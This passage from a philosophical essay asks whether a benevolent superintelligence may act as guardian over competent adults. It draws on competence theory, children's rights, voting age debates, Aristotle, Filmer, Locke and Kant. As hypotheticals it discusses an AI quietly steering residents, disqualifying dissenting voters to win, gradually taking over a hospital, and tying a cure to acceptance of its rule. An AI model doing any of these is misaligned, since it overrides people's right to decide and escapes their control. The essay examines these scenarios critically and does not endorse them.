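This removes some oddities of the comparative view. The friend with brilliant parents is free at 52, because she has reached the level the decision needs. The thirteen-year-old who is nearly as able as her parents still isn't ready to sign a lease, but her parents aren't good enough to decide for her, so somebody else should. Neither simple test allows for a change of guardian, because under both, the ward becomes free as soon as her current guardian's authority ends.

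With a superintelligence as guardian, though, the gap is always large enough to satisfy the second half of the formula, so the result depends only on whether *c* is below *T*. For the lease and the original hospital, *c* is not below *T*, so the mixed test gives the townspeople the same answer as the sufficient view.

A defender of the parental reply might read "low enough" and "enough better" differently, so that a larger gap makes up for a smaller shortfall in competence. A doctor slightly better than you could take over only if you were nearly helpless, while a superintelligence could take over if you were a little less than competent. If a large enough gap could make up for any level of competence, the mixed test would become the comparative one again. The case of children doesn't settle which reading is right, since small children are both very incompetent and far behind their parents.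 The clearest evidence comes from competent adults who are far behind an expert. When a patient of sound mind refuses an operation that a world-class surgeon recommends, people don't usually think the surgeon's skill makes the refusal count for less. The gap between patient and surgeon is much smaller than the gap between a person and a superintelligence, but it is large enough that we would already see the refusal lose weight if the size of the gap mattered.

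The question is more complicated for a town than for an individual. Estlund says that a "competence gap" can justify paternalism in special cases, such as children, where stepping in would tend to prevent serious enough mistakes. He then asks why a similar gap couldn't justify subjecting people to laws that others make. He doesn't think asserting a right of collective self-rule answers this, just as asserting a right to run one's own life doesn't settle how large a difference in competence would override it. So the townspeople can't end the argument about the hospital just by saying it is theirs; they also have to show that they are competent enough for the right to hold.

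### Higher stakes

Perhaps the townspeople need more competence to run a hospital than to sign a lease simply because patients may die. In *Deciding for Others* (1990), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that *T* should rise with the risk. The more serious the harm a patient can expect from a choice, "the higher should be the standard of decision-making capacity".

An example in Bromwich and Millum (2026), *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, shows the appeal of a standard of competence that rises with risk. Medhi has moderate dementia and has given blood for many years. He understands what giving blood involves, but he can't keep in mind how it differs from giving plasma. He also has leukaemia, and doctors have offered him a place in a trial of an experimental drug, which he wrongly believes will cure him. Most people would let him give blood but wouldn't leave the decision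 about the trial entirely to him. A fixed standard high enough to stop him deciding about the trial alone would also stop him deciding to give blood. A standard that rises with risk gives the right answer in both cases because it demands more competence for the trial.

In the hospital case, suppose that *T* starts at 50 and rises by one point for each additional death a year that a choice is expected to cause. Before the superintelligence arrived, the best alternative to the town's hospital was another one just like it, so running it caused no additional deaths and *T* was 50. Once the superintelligence offers to run the hospital with 5 deaths a year instead of 40, the town's choice to keep running it would cause 35 additional deaths a year, and *T* rises to 85. The townspeople are still at 70, so they now count as incompetent because a better alternative exists, even though their work is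 no harder and they are no worse at it.

Measuring risk against the best available alternative makes the test depend on the guardian's ability, which it was supposed to leave out. Every improvement in the superintelligence makes refusing it riskier, and so makes its wards less entitled to refuse. Buchanan and Brock had doctors and patients in mind, and in medicine the best alternative improves slowly. Their followers could avoid the problem by measuring harm against a fixed baseline, such as what hospitals achieved before the superintelligence, but they would need a reason related to competence for ignoring the 35 deaths.

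Bromwich and Millum doubt that risk has much to do with competence. Someone who can juggle three balls but not four fails at four because she drops them, regardless of the danger. They describe a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. She wants the operation because she correctly believes it will save her life. She also agrees to an extra X-ray, although she can't understand its small long-term risks or compare them with its benefits. The decision about the operation has higher stakes but is simpler, and she makes it well. Under a standard of competence that rises with risk, doctors might find her competent to decide about the X-ray but not about the operation.

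Buchanan and Brock accept that a patient might be competent to agree to an operation but not to refuse it, because refusing is more dangerous. Bromwich and Millum reply that someone who is able only to agree hasn't really been given a decision to make. DeMarco (2002), in *Competence and Paternalism*, also rejects this kind of sliding scale, on which riskier choices require more competence. If the townspeople were competent to accept the superintelligence's offer but not to turn it down, a vote to reject it would not count.

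### Consent and responsibility

Bromwich and Millum think the debate has confused two rights that competent adults have. One is the power to change what others may do to them, as a patient does by consenting to surgery. The other is a claim against paternalism, which is interference with their decisions for their own good. Philosophers have generally assumed that the same abilities give people both rights. Bromwich and Millum argue that the power to consent requires only the capacity to value something, which means caring about it steadily, thinking it worth caring about and treating it as a reason to act. The claim against paternalism requires the more demanding capacity to be responsible for one's actions.

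Their account explains why children seem partly competent. An eight-year-old can buy a $10.99 toy with her own money, and nobody needs to stop her even if the purchase is slightly foolish. If she empties her savings account to buy an $8,000 gaming system, the shopkeeper should refuse to sell it. She has the power to make both purchases, but she can't yet take responsibility for them, so adults may step in when the stakes are high enough. In England and Wales, a sufficiently mature fourteen-year-old can consent to treatment that is in her interests, but doctors may override her if she refuses surgery for a ruptured appendix. In both cases, risk affects whether stepping in is worthwhile, but not how competent the child is.

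If a competent adult understands a danger and turns down help, she takes responsibility for the consequences. Any harm to her is still real, but others should normally leave it out when they consider whether to interfere. This supplies the explanation the sufficient view needed earlier for why a large gap in competence can count for nothing once someone is above the threshold.

The townspeople seem competent enough to decide. They understand the death rates, see that the figures apply to them, can reason about what they care about, and can reach a decision on that basis. If they ran the hospital carelessly, people would blame them, and nobody would accept the excuse that only a superintelligence would have been more careful. It would be strange to hold them responsible for their decisions while denying that they are responsible enough to make them.

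Growing complexity could threaten this as well. People aren't responsible for results they couldn't have foreseen, and in a world a superintelligence designed, they might foresee very little. But Bromwich and Millum add that it is enough for a person to understand either the relevant information or the implications of not having it. A patient who knows nothing about how a drug works can still understand that her doctor knows more, that she may be making a mistake, and that she could die of it. If she refuses the drug anyway, she has taken responsibility for a risk she can't calculate. People can probably keep taking responsibility in this way long after they stop understanding the details.

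Like many philosophers, Bromwich and Millum think that most rights give way when enough is at stake, so a minor interference may be permissible even with a fully competent adult if it prevents a very grave harm. Taking over a hospital isn't minor, but silently correcting one fatal prescription might be, and so might correcting the next. A superintelligence that corrected every serious error would save most of the 35 lives, and might end up running the hospital without ever having taken it over. The account would have to count these interventions together, and it isn't obvious how.

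Each adult can take responsibility only for her own safety, so all of this still depends on the patients having voted for local control.

### What the death rate measures

So far *c* and *g* have been points on an invented scale. The town would have to use something it could count, most obviously avoidable deaths.

Suppose that before the superintelligence arrived, people thought a decent hospital of this size should have no more than 45 avoidable deaths a year. On the sufficient view, the town passes with 40. On the comparative view, with a tolerated gap of 10 deaths, it fails because the superintelligence has 5, a gap of 35. But if the local doctors get down to 12, the gap is only 7 and they pass, even though they are still nowhere near the superintelligence in general ability. They can get this close because the number of deaths can't fall below zero, which leaves the superintelligence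 little room to stay ahead. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, since a careful ten-year-old can play it as well as any superintelligence could. So comparative authority needn't be permanent in every area of life, and a guardian that applied the test honestly would have to give up its authority in some areas.

But medicine probably isn't much like noughts and crosses. Suppose the superintelligence discovers a cure for a cancer that kills 60 people a year in the town, and the local doctors can't administer it. Deaths that used to be nobody's fault are now avoidable, so the town's figure rises from 12 to 72, although none of its doctors got any worse. The town fails the comparative test again, and it fails the sufficient test too, because 72 is well above 45.

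Someone who holds the sufficient view therefore has to specify the method of counting as well as the number. The town could count only mistakes in treatments that its doctors offer, and its figure would stay at 12. That would fairly measure whether the doctors are competent, but it wouldn't help the 60 people with cancer. Those people could still get the cure without a new guardian. The local doctors could refer them to the superintelligence, as small hospitals already refer patients to larger ones, and the town could go on running everything else.

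## Child liberation and the arbitrary age line

The townspeople count as competent because they can understand the death rates and decide what matters to them, but some twelve-year-olds can do that too. Most philosophers find this awkward, but in the 1970s a few American writers welcomed it and concluded that the law was wrong about children.

### Equal rights for children

John Holt's *Escape from Childhood* and Richard Farson's *Birthrights*, both from 1974, argue that children should have essentially the same rights as adults. Rich (1983), in *Paternalistic Schools and Children's Rights*, lists some of these rights: to choose where to live, vote, take a job and manage their own education.

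Both writers objected to compulsory schooling. Holt thought it violated civil liberties so badly that "few adults would stand for it", and wanted young people to decide whether, when and by whom they would be taught. Farson thought schools existed mainly to keep the social system going, partly through indoctrination. Few people would think the state was justified in making forty-year-olds sit in a classroom all day because they knew little about money, and Holt and Farson ask why ignorance justifies doing this to a ten-year-old. Their proposal is also a little less wild than it sounds, since a contented six-year-old with a right to leave home could still stay.

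A six-year-old who did use these rights might come to harm. Howard Cohen's *Equal Rights for Children* (1980) tries to solve this problem with "borrowed capacities". Adults who rely on lawyers, accountants and doctors for knowledge they lack are still exercising their own rights. Cohen thought children could do the same through agents. A ten-year-old who inherits £20,000 needn't understand bonds if she has an adviser who does.

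Rich objects that this works only if the child and the agent are roughly equal in intelligence, moral judgement and experience. Otherwise the child can't assess the advice, and the agent is really making the decision.

The town could use a superintelligence without becoming its ward if, much as in Cohen's idea, the machine advised and the townspeople decided. Rich's objection is stronger here, because a ten-year-old is much closer in ability to her accountant than anyone would be to a superintelligence. Still, adults manage with experts whose reasoning they can't follow by getting second opinions, looking at results, and dismissing those who do badly. The town could do this too, provided it had a second source of advice that didn't depend on the first.

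The philosopher Laura Purdy replied to the liberationists in *In Their Best Interest?* (1992) that freedom given too early can damage freedom later. Suppose a boy leaves school at eight because he is allowed to. At twenty-five he can't read a contract or stick to a plan, which limits what he can do. Rich similarly separates negative freedom, which is the absence of restraint, from positive freedom, which also requires the ability and means to act. Compulsory schooling reduces a child's negative freedom now but will probably increase their positive freedom. He cites the psychologist Diana Baumrind, who held that self-determination grows out of adult authority in the early years.

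This seems to answer Holt well enough about eight-year-olds. But it justifies a restriction only if the person restricted ends up freer, and losing their hospital won't make the townspeople freer. Rich's own position is harder to apply to them. He says that a teacher needn't step in when a pupil with a mental disability is willing and able to do something, "even though less ably than the teacher", which would favour the town. But he also accepts "lack of essential knowledge" as a reason for paternalism, even towards mature students, and a superintelligence could find such a lack in anyone.

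### The infected foot

A 2020 article in *The Journal of Ethics* argues that the usual defence of the age line fails by its own reasoning. Most people hold what the article calls the childhood relevance view, that whether someone may be overruled for their own good can depend merely on whether they are a child. When pressed for a reason, they say that children lack capacities that adults have. But that reason supports a different principle, the capacities relevance view, on which what matters is whether someone has those capacities. The article does not ask for equal rights for children.

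The two principles usually give the same answer, so the article describes a case in which they don't. Two patients, aged 12 and 42, come to a hospital with identical foot infections. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance if the doctor amputates. Both say that they understand the risk and would rather accept it than lose the foot. The doctor finds that both understand the probabilities and what death is, and know that people live fairly normal lives with a prosthetic foot. Neither has an unusual athletic or professional reason for wanting to keep the real one. The doctor tells both patients that they are choosing poorly. She says that the decision is still the adult's to make, but that she needn't respect the child's because it is a poor one.

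If the child asks why, the doctor can't reply that adults choose better, because this adult has chosen just as badly. The doctor might say that the adult can do many other things, such as manage a mortgage. The child could answer that a mortgage has nothing to do with a foot, and that she has sensible habits of her own, such as not smoking, which many adults can't manage.

The doctor could look for a more general incapacity that all children have and adults don't. But according to the article, none of the usual candidates separates the two groups.

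- *Thinking about the future.* When the psychologists Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff asked small children to pick the items they would need in an imagined future situation, 74% of three-year-olds and 97% of five-year-olds chose correctly.
- *Settled values.* In a Pew survey, about half of Americans had changed their religion, and more of them had done so as adults than as minors.
- *Acting on principles of one's own*, which is roughly Schapiro's test. Lawrence Kohlberg and colleagues followed people's moral reasoning for twenty years and dropped their highest, Kantian stage because none of their subjects reached it. Fewer than one in ten ever reached the stage below.

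Adults are better at most of these things on average, but most older children would meet any standard that nearly all adults meet. A standard strict enough to exclude every twelve-year-old would also exclude a great many adults.

The argument is strongest against theories that rest on capacities, and Franklin-Hall's doesn't rest entirely on them. He could say that the doctor should overrule the child because her life has barely begun, while the 42-year-old is well into a life that he has directed himself. Many people would probably accept this, but it means the doctor should overrule the girl even if she has reasoned as well as the man.

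### When adolescents reason as well as adults

Research on medical consent suggests that there are real children like the twelve-year-old patient. In *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) argue that children should be able to give full consent to clinical research from the age of twelve. They draw on a structured interview, which *Involvement and Autonomy of Minors in Medical Settings* describes as measuring whether a child understands the information, appreciates it, can reason about it and can express a choice. Children older than about 11.2 years were generally competent.

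*Children’s Understanding of Informed Assents in Research Studies* reports early signs of a similar age, around twelve, for decisions about treatment. It also finds that children's understanding depends directly on how the health professional explains things. The same is presumably true of adults, in which case a superintelligence that explained the hospital badly would underestimate the townspeople's competence.

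The largest international comparison of this kind separates reasoning from self-control. For *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries, including China, Kenya, Jordan, Sweden and the United States. Each person spent two hours on computerised tasks. The researchers measured cognitive capacity with tests of working memory and verbal fluency, such as repeating a string of digits backwards. They measured what they call psychosocial maturity by whether people resisted pressure from friends, waited for a larger reward, learned to avoid losing bets, and paused to plan before starting a puzzle.

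Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16, but psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. They call this difference a "maturity gap" and recommend two legal age boundaries, one at perhaps 16 for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and another at 18 or later for decisions in which those pressures are likely to interfere.

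Cognitive capacity followed a much more regular pattern across countries than psychosocial maturity did. It levelled off at around 16 everywhere except Jordan, although it rose again slightly in a few countries towards the end of the age range. Psychosocial maturity showed no significant relation to age in Jordan or Kenya, and in Colombia it declined after the mid-twenties. Across the whole sample, age explained only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so age is a poor guide to a person's self-control. The study compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone as they grew up.

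Other research finds that people reach adult performance later than 16. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Two of the datasets followed the same people over time. The study examined executive function, the abilities people use to pursue goals, such as planning, switching between tasks and holding back a response. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15 and more slowly between 15 and 18, then settled at adult levels between 18 and 20.

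The two results are partly compatible, because executive function includes some of the self-control that Icenogle and colleagues measured separately. But both studies tested working memory, so part of the disagreement is about when a flattening curve counts as flat. All these tasks are also quite different from real decisions, so someone who can repeat eight digits backwards may still be very bad at choosing a hospital.

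### Votes at sixteen

Campaigners for a lower voting age draw on the first boundary. A voter has weeks to think, can ask anyone for advice, and marks the ballot alone, so a sixteen-year-old seems as well equipped to vote as an adult. Opponents can answer that the ability to resist other people's influence matures late. Lynette Thompson, a psychologist, told Northeastern Global News that brain biology is probably less of a problem than the influence others have over a sixteen-year-old. But adults also vote as their friends and families do, and nobody tests whether they can resist that influence before letting them vote.

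Britain is partway through changing its voting age. Sixteen-year-olds can already vote in devolved elections in Scotland and Wales, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Why voting isn’t like drinking or smoking*. The age is still 18 for general elections and for local elections in England. In February 2026 the government introduced the Representation of the People Bill to lower it to 16 throughout the UK, according to Full Fact's *Is the government delivering on its pledge to give 16 and 17-year-olds* (2026). The Bill passed the Commons and had its second reading in the Lords on 14 September, The Cambridge Town Owl's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026) reports. It was not yet law on 24 November, when it was still in committee in the Lords, according to *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026), a notice from BOVF, a group for British voters abroad.

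The official case for the Bill hardly mentions psychology. The UK government's *Votes at 16* (2026) argues that today's decisions will affect young people for the rest of their lives, and that voting early will get them used to taking part. The first argument applies equally to six-year-olds, who will live with the results for longer. Excluding them requires some minimum level of competence, which the government doesn't specify.

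Two peers, Baroness Coffey and Baroness Fox, have proposed an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) that would change its voting age from 16 to 17, in order to "probe why 16 has been chosen". Lord Udny-Lister proposes keeping the age at 18 for Commons elections, which would match the minimum age for becoming an MP. He also proposes a referendum on the change. The evidence suggests that 10 is too young and 25 needlessly old, but it can't settle whether 16, 17 or 18 is right.

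The Electoral Reform Society argues that the law can reasonably set different ages for different things, because alcohol and tobacco do lasting harm to their users and voting doesn't. This is a fair answer to people who ask why someone too young for beer should choose a government. It also shows that a ban on voting at sixteen has to rest largely on protecting other people rather than on paternalism, since everybody lives with the result if sixteen-year-olds vote foolishly. The Bill would mainly give them a share in running the country, rather than freedom to run their own lives.

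### Two lessons for a superintelligent guardian

Someone who accepts the argument about the infected foot could draw either of two opposite conclusions about a superintelligence.

One possibility is that the parental reply is wrong to assume that loving authority over much less competent people is acceptable in families. If the doctor wrongs the twelve-year-old, and parents wrong capable children in similar ways every day, then some of that authority was never acceptable, and comparing a superintelligence to parents can't excuse more of it. A defender could compare the townspeople to toddlers instead, whom parents clearly may overrule, whatever Holt and Farson thought. But the townspeople can read a table of death rates, argue about it and keep to a decision. They are more like capable adolescents, the children over whom parents' authority is most doubtful.

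The other conclusion is much worse for the town. The case shows only that the doctor should treat her two patients alike. She could do that by respecting both refusals, or by amputating each patient's foot and raising their chances of survival from 50% to 99%. A superintelligence convinced that age is irrelevant might well amputate. In a similar example from the article, Abby, an adult, and Cathy, a child, both lack the self-control to give up a dangerous diet, and mild coercion would work on both. If it is right to coerce Cathy, it seems right to coerce Abby too. The article admits that many people would resist this conclusion, which they can do by appealing to the age line.

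If a superintelligence were the guardian, a great many people would be in Abby's position. On the article's account, people's capacities rule out paternalism when they are enough to secure the benefit, or avoid the harm, that concerns the guardian. The town's doctors can't cut deaths from 40 to 5 by themselves, so their capacities don't rule out a takeover, however good the doctors are by ordinary standards. This test ends up comparing people with their guardian, as does a standard of competence that rises with risk.

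As a second safeguard, the article requires that the benefit outweigh the cost to the person overruled. It suggests that the main cost is the anguish and humiliation of being overruled, which children also feel. That gives a guardian a good reason to be gentler with children, but it protects only people who know they are being overruled. If a superintelligence quietly steered the townspeople into changing their minds, none of them would feel humiliated. To explain why this would still wrong them, one has to say that they were entitled to decide, even if they never noticed the loss.

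The liberationists' demand for consistency can therefore protect the town only if it is combined with the sufficient view of competence. Without that view, consistency would mean taking rights away from adults rather than extending them to capable children.

### The case for a birthday

The usual defence of an age line is that the authorities can't examine everyone, so they use age as a rough substitute. The article argues that they often know more about a person than her age, and that they do examine people individually when they want to, as in driving tests and in hearings about whether an elderly adult needs a guardian. A superintelligence would remove this practical defence, since it could examine every resident accurately and with almost no effort. Anyone who valued the age line only as a substitute would then have to accept individual examinations.

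A better defence of the age line is that a guardian can apply it without interpreting anything. The article suggests that refusing treatment, living on junk food or binge drinking is more direct evidence than age that someone can't look after their own welfare. That will sometimes be true, but if a guardian reasons this way, the people it judges incapable will mostly be those who disagree with it.

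Suppose the town has 10,000 adults, of whom 7,000 vote to run the hospital themselves and 3,000 vote to leave it with the superintelligence. The superintelligence then assesses who is fit to vote on such questions. It reasonably treats voting for a choice that would lead to 35 more deaths a year as some evidence of poor judgement. It disqualifies only the 4,500 people it has real doubts about, all of them from the majority. The superintelligence then wins the next vote by 3,000 to 2,500, without having lied to anybody and possibly without having wanted to win.

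Schrag defended a firm line because rulers can't be trusted to be kind. That reason no longer applies if the guardian is kind, but this one still does, because the problem is an honest disagreement about what good judgement is. Under an age line, the 4,500 would have kept their votes.

Reed and Johnston (1980), in *Children's Liberation*, reply to Schrag that human development is obviously a continuum, so he was right to worry that his age line was a "noble lie". But people can use an age line without believing anything false about it. Drivers obey a 30 mph speed limit without thinking that something changes in the car at 31. An age line is also fairer than most crude rules, because everyone spends time on both sides of it.

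A guardian could still move the line, for example by raising the age of majority to 60, but it would have to take adult status from its supporters as well as its critics, all at once and in public. Individual assessment lets a guardian take that status from one person at a time, with a plausible report on each.

A crude line harms people like the twelve-year-old with the infected foot. The town could reduce that harm by letting anyone below the line come of age early if they pass an assessment, much as a mature fourteen-year-old in England can already consent to some medical treatment. Nobody above the line could lose their standing by failing one. The hardest cases would then be adults whose minds have failed. A man with advanced dementia can't meaningfully refuse an amputation, so somebody has to decide for him. If the town makes an exception for him, somebody must also judge who else it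 covers. The residents could give that job to a human court, though the judges would probably want the superintelligence's opinion.

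## Rulers as fathers, from Aristotle to Mill

A superintelligence that runs a town's hospital and advises the judges who decide which adults are unfit to choose for themselves is governing people as well as caring for them. Defenders of strong rulers have compared them to fathers since ancient times, so most of the good objections are old too. Critics have complained that many fathers are bad, that a ruler's fatherly authority never ends, and that such rulers treat their equals as children. The first complaint does not apply to a guardian that is assumed to be benevolent and competent. Most of these authors also assumed that rulers and subjects have similar abilities, so whether their other complaints apply to a superintelligence depends on the reasons each author gave.

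### A king of the same kind as his subjects

In *Politics*, Aristotle argues that kings, statesmen, heads of households and slave-owners exercise different kinds of rule. Some Greeks thought they differed only in how many people they ruled. A father rules his children like a king, through love and the respect due to age. Children's ability to deliberate is immature, but they grow up to be citizens. Free citizens take turns ruling and obeying, because Aristotle takes their natures to be equal. A ruler who governs citizens as a father governs children is therefore treating equals as inferiors.

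A superintelligence could reply that it isn't the townspeople's equal, and Aristotle seems to support this reply. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that a true king surpasses his subjects in everything good and needs nothing more for himself, so he can attend to their interests. In Book III of the *Politics* he imagines someone so outstanding in virtue and political ability that he is like a god among men, and concludes that everyone else should gladly obey him for life. If the objection depends on the ruler and the ruled being equals, it doesn't apply to a ruler like this.

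But in Book I Aristotle adds a condition. A king should be superior to his subjects and yet "of the same kin or kind with them", or, in another translation, "of the same species". A father meets this condition because he was once a child and his son will one day be what he is now. The superintelligence does not, because it has never been a townsperson and no townsperson will become a superintelligence. The closest remaining match in Aristotle's scheme is human rule over tame animals, which he thinks benefits the animals by keeping them alive. That comparison is close to Minsky's remark about pets, and few defenders of the parental reply would want it.

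Aristotle's defence of slavery is a nastier comparison. He says that a natural slave can follow reason but doesn't possess it, and can't deliberate at all. The townspeople don't fit that description, because they argued about their hospital and then voted, even though they could never have devised the treatments they understand once the superintelligence explains them. Aristotle's view of women is more awkward for anyone relying on him. He admits that women deliberate, but says that their deliberation lacks authority and gives their husbands permanent rule over them. So he had no general objection to unending authority over competent adults, and he judged those who already ruled to be naturally fit for it.

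Burroughs (2012), in *Ideal Adults, Deficient Children*, argues that philosophers from Plato to Rawls have defined the child mainly by what it lacks, and have idealised the adult to do so. A superintelligence could become the new ideal, and everything an adult can't do would then count as a deficiency, including things nobody had expected adults to do.

### Filmer's grey-headed children

Robert Filmer's *Patriarcha*, written in about 1640 and first printed in 1680, is the best-known defence of kings as fathers. Filmer argues that Adam had royal authority over his children, who had authority over their own children but remained under Adam. Later kings are, or should count as, the heirs of the first fathers, so they have a father's power over their subjects. A king owes his people "an universal fatherly care", but they can't hold him to it. A father governs by his own will, Filmer says, and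 no nation lets children take action against a parent for governing them unjustly.

Filmer couldn't see how anyone's children, even grown ones, could be free from subjection to their parents, and he accepted that a boy who inherits a throne has a father's right over "many a grey-headed multitude". His theory gives little support to rule by a superintelligence. If a boy may rule old men, the right to rule doesn't depend on knowing more. It comes from descent, and people aren't descended from a superintelligence. Filmer's theory would more naturally place the machine under the engineers who made it.

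One of Filmer's arguments doesn't depend on Adam. People put "implicit faith" in the humblest craftsman when he is working at his own craft, so Filmer thinks they should trust a prince even more in the secrets of government, which he thinks are beyond anyone who doesn't deal with them every hour. A defender of the superintelligence could make the same argument about medicine. But a customer who trusts a cobbler's judgement about leather still decides whether to buy the shoes. Filmer also asks who should judge when a people has lawful cause to remove its king, and he thinks it would be dangerous to let the people judge. The question is fair, but he doesn't apply it to a king who judges his own case.

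Algernon Sidney answered Filmer in a chapter headed *Every Man that hath Children, hath the right of a Father*. He compares what a child of eight owes a father with what is owed by a man of fifty who supports himself and has his own family. Sidney argues that a child who knows nothing should submit completely, but that the same reasoning allows grown men, and often requires them, to examine a command before they obey it. He adds that however obedient Noah's sons may have been, their example can't oblige him to hand himself over to "one who is not my father".

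His first point is about authority that continues after the reason for it has gone, and it mostly holds even when the ruler is superior. A man of fifty may be unable to check a superintelligence's reasoning, but he can judge it by its results, as he judges his doctor. His second point holds completely, since being more intelligent would not make the machine anyone's father.

### Locke on parental power

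John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* gives a fuller reply. Locke first objects to the word "paternal". Mothers have an equal claim to their children's obedience, so the power is parental, and a power that two people share is a poor model for absolute monarchy. He then derives the power from parents' duty to look after children who can't yet use reason. While a boy lacks understanding, "he that understands for him, must will for him too". Locke compares these bonds to swaddling clothes, which age and reason loosen until they drop off. A father loses the power if he stops caring for his child, and a foster-father who takes over the care gains it.

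By that reasoning a superintelligence could hold parental power over the town's orphans if it brought them up. It would lose that power once they grew up, because Locke separates obedience from honour. A grown son owes his parents respect, gratitude and support for life, but he needn't obey a father who treats him "still as a boy". A king owes his mother honour without being her subject. If a superintelligence has twice saved a woman's life, she may owe it more gratitude than she can express, but that gives it no right to make laws for her.

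Locke also denies that greater ability gives anyone the right to rule other adults. He grants that age, virtue or "excellency of parts and merit" can raise some people above others, but he thinks each person still has an equal right not to live under someone else's will. He therefore objects both to unending authority and to treating equals as children. A more talented ruler doesn't refute him, because he never claimed that people were equal in talent. He did accept the authority of one immeasurably superior being, God, but he describes children as God's "workmanship", so God's claim rests partly on having made them. A superintelligence would have no such claim over people, because people would have made it.

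Locke also explains why sensible adults might stay under a father's rule. In early times, families often lived far from others. The father had always settled his children's quarrels and was fond of them, so when they grew up, Locke asks, "who fitter to rule them?" The children had no wish to leave, so they didn't bother to distinguish minority from full age. Fathers became monarchs "by an insensible change", and Locke insists that their new power came from the children's tacit consent. As evidence, he argues that such a father could also have punished a passing stranger for killing one of his children, although he was not the stranger's father.

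The town could slide into permanent childhood in the same way. The superintelligence settles disputes well, people grow attached to it, and after two generations nobody can say when its authority over adults began. If this counts as consent, the authority ends when people withdraw it, so the superintelligence would have to leave when they asked. Locke also calls the children's consent "scarce avoidable", which makes it rather weak support for a monarchy.

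Locke notices another hold that fathers have over grown children, the power to leave an estate to whichever child pleases them. This has nothing to do with fatherhood either, since a Frenchman could get the same hold over an Englishman by promising him an estate. Similarly, if a superintelligence supplied a cancer cure only to towns that accepted its rule, most towns would probably accept in order to get the cure.

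### People who never reach the age of reason

The defender's best support in Locke is section 60. Locke says there that some people, through defects "out of the ordinary course of nature", never gain enough reason to know the law and live within its rules. He calls them "lunatics and ideots" and says that their parents' government over them never ends, so he accepts that parental authority can properly last a lifetime. The defender can add that everyone is in this position compared with a superintelligence, because its understanding of how to live is as far beyond adults as the law of England is beyond a baby.

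But Locke's test is whether someone can know the law he lives under, not how he compares with his guardian. English law presumed this ability at twenty-one, and sometimes earlier. The same standard that made the father free makes the son free. Locke quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who thought common sense could recognise this level of reason more easily than learned people could define it. The townspeople pass, because they make contracts, keep the law and know when they are breaking it. If they failed, so would all the fathers Locke had in mind, and section 60 could not treat failure as an exception to the ordinary course of nature.

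The defender could then argue that a superintelligence might govern through rules too intricate for any human to know. Locke holds that nobody can be under a law that has not reached him, but he says this about infants, who get a guardian, so the principle alone doesn't rule out a guardian for the townspeople. A better answer is that the townspeople could know simpler laws, unlike infants, who can't know any. Locke thinks the purpose of law is "to preserve and enlarge freedom". A ruler who made the law unknowable, and then governed people because they didn't know it, would be using law for the opposite purpose.

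Even where section 60 applies, it gives the guardian less power than a defender of permanent rule would want. The guardianship lasts only while the person is incapable, and Hooker's list includes people who lack the use of reason "for the present", so a guardian has to keep checking for recovery. Locke also denies that parents have power over a child's life or property, and he thinks the care of people who never gain reason is hardly evidence for royal power. A superintelligence could look after a man with advanced dementia on these terms, but doing so would give it no authority over his neighbours.

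### A despot who means well

Locke trusted most parents to be gentle, and Kant went further by granting that a fatherly ruler might be kind. But in *Theory and Practice* (1793) he still calls fatherly government "the greatest conceivable despotism". Its subjects must wait passively for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. Kant wants what he calls a patriotic government, in which everyone, including the head of state, treats the country as something they have inherited and must pass on.

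Kant argues that people disagree about what happiness consists of, so any law that aims at happiness imposes one person's idea of it on others. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), he thought government exists to protect people's freedom to determine and pursue their own ends, as far as this is compatible with the same freedom for others. This is an objection to treating people who can hold rights as if they were children. It doesn't depend on equal ability, since Kant says people can be equal before the law even when some have great "mental superiority" over others.

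A superintelligence might offer to learn each resident's own idea of happiness and serve that. This is a good reply on many subjects, such as diet or music, but it doesn't work for the hospital, because the residents who want the superintelligence to run it and those who want to run it themselves can't both have their way. Even where it works, people would still have their own kind of happiness as a favour from the ruler, not as a right.

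Kant also argues that nobody can sign away all their rights, because the contract would take away their right to make contracts and so cancel itself. He says that a person can't become "like a domestic animal", even one whose owner has promised not to kill or maim it. A vote to become the superintelligence's wards in everything would be void by this argument, and by Mill's argument about slavery contracts.

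Other parts of Kant's theory are less useful to the town. He judges whether a law is just by asking whether a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would refuse when asked, so an absolute ruler can make just laws without consulting anyone. He also restricts the vote to men who are their own masters, meaning those who support themselves by property or a skill. A wig-maker qualifies because he sells wigs, but a barber doesn't because he sells only his labour, though Kant admits that the line is hard to draw. If a superintelligence did all the town's work and supported everybody, nobody would be their own master. The law would protect them all, but none of them would have a say in making it. Anyone who wants to use Kant's objection against a superintelligence has to drop the requirement that voters support themselves.

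### Minority that people keep up themselves

Nine years earlier, Kant's *What is Enlightenment?* (1784) had objected to minority that continues after the need for it has gone, and had put much of the blame on the wards. Kant thought laziness and cowardice keep many adults immature "long after nature has released them" from other people's guidance. They rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician for diet, and needn't think as long as they can pay. Their guardians have also made sure that growing up looks dangerous as well as difficult.

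A superintelligence would make such dependence more tempting and more sensible. Someone who follows excellent medical advice isn't necessarily lazy. A guardian may also be telling the truth when it warns that more patients would die in the town's own hospital. Kant's complaint would still apply if the guardian gave that warning every year and never taught anyone to perform surgery.

Kant's remedy is fairly modest. He allows the authorities to restrict what people say in their official posts, but thinks everyone must be free to address the reading public as a scholar. A surgeon in the superintelligence's hospital might have to follow its instructions during an operation, but could publish an article that evening arguing that the instructions were wrong. A benevolent guardian could permit this immediately, with little risk to patients.

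The political theorist Robert Taylor argues that Kant consistently supported enlightened absolutism as part of a transition to democracy. On Taylor's reading, the monarch would begin the transition, and each stage could serve the monarch's own short-run interest. Kings need money and soldiers from their subjects, so they might give something in return. A superintelligence might need nothing from anyone, in which case its only reason to begin the transition would be that it thought self-government was good for people.

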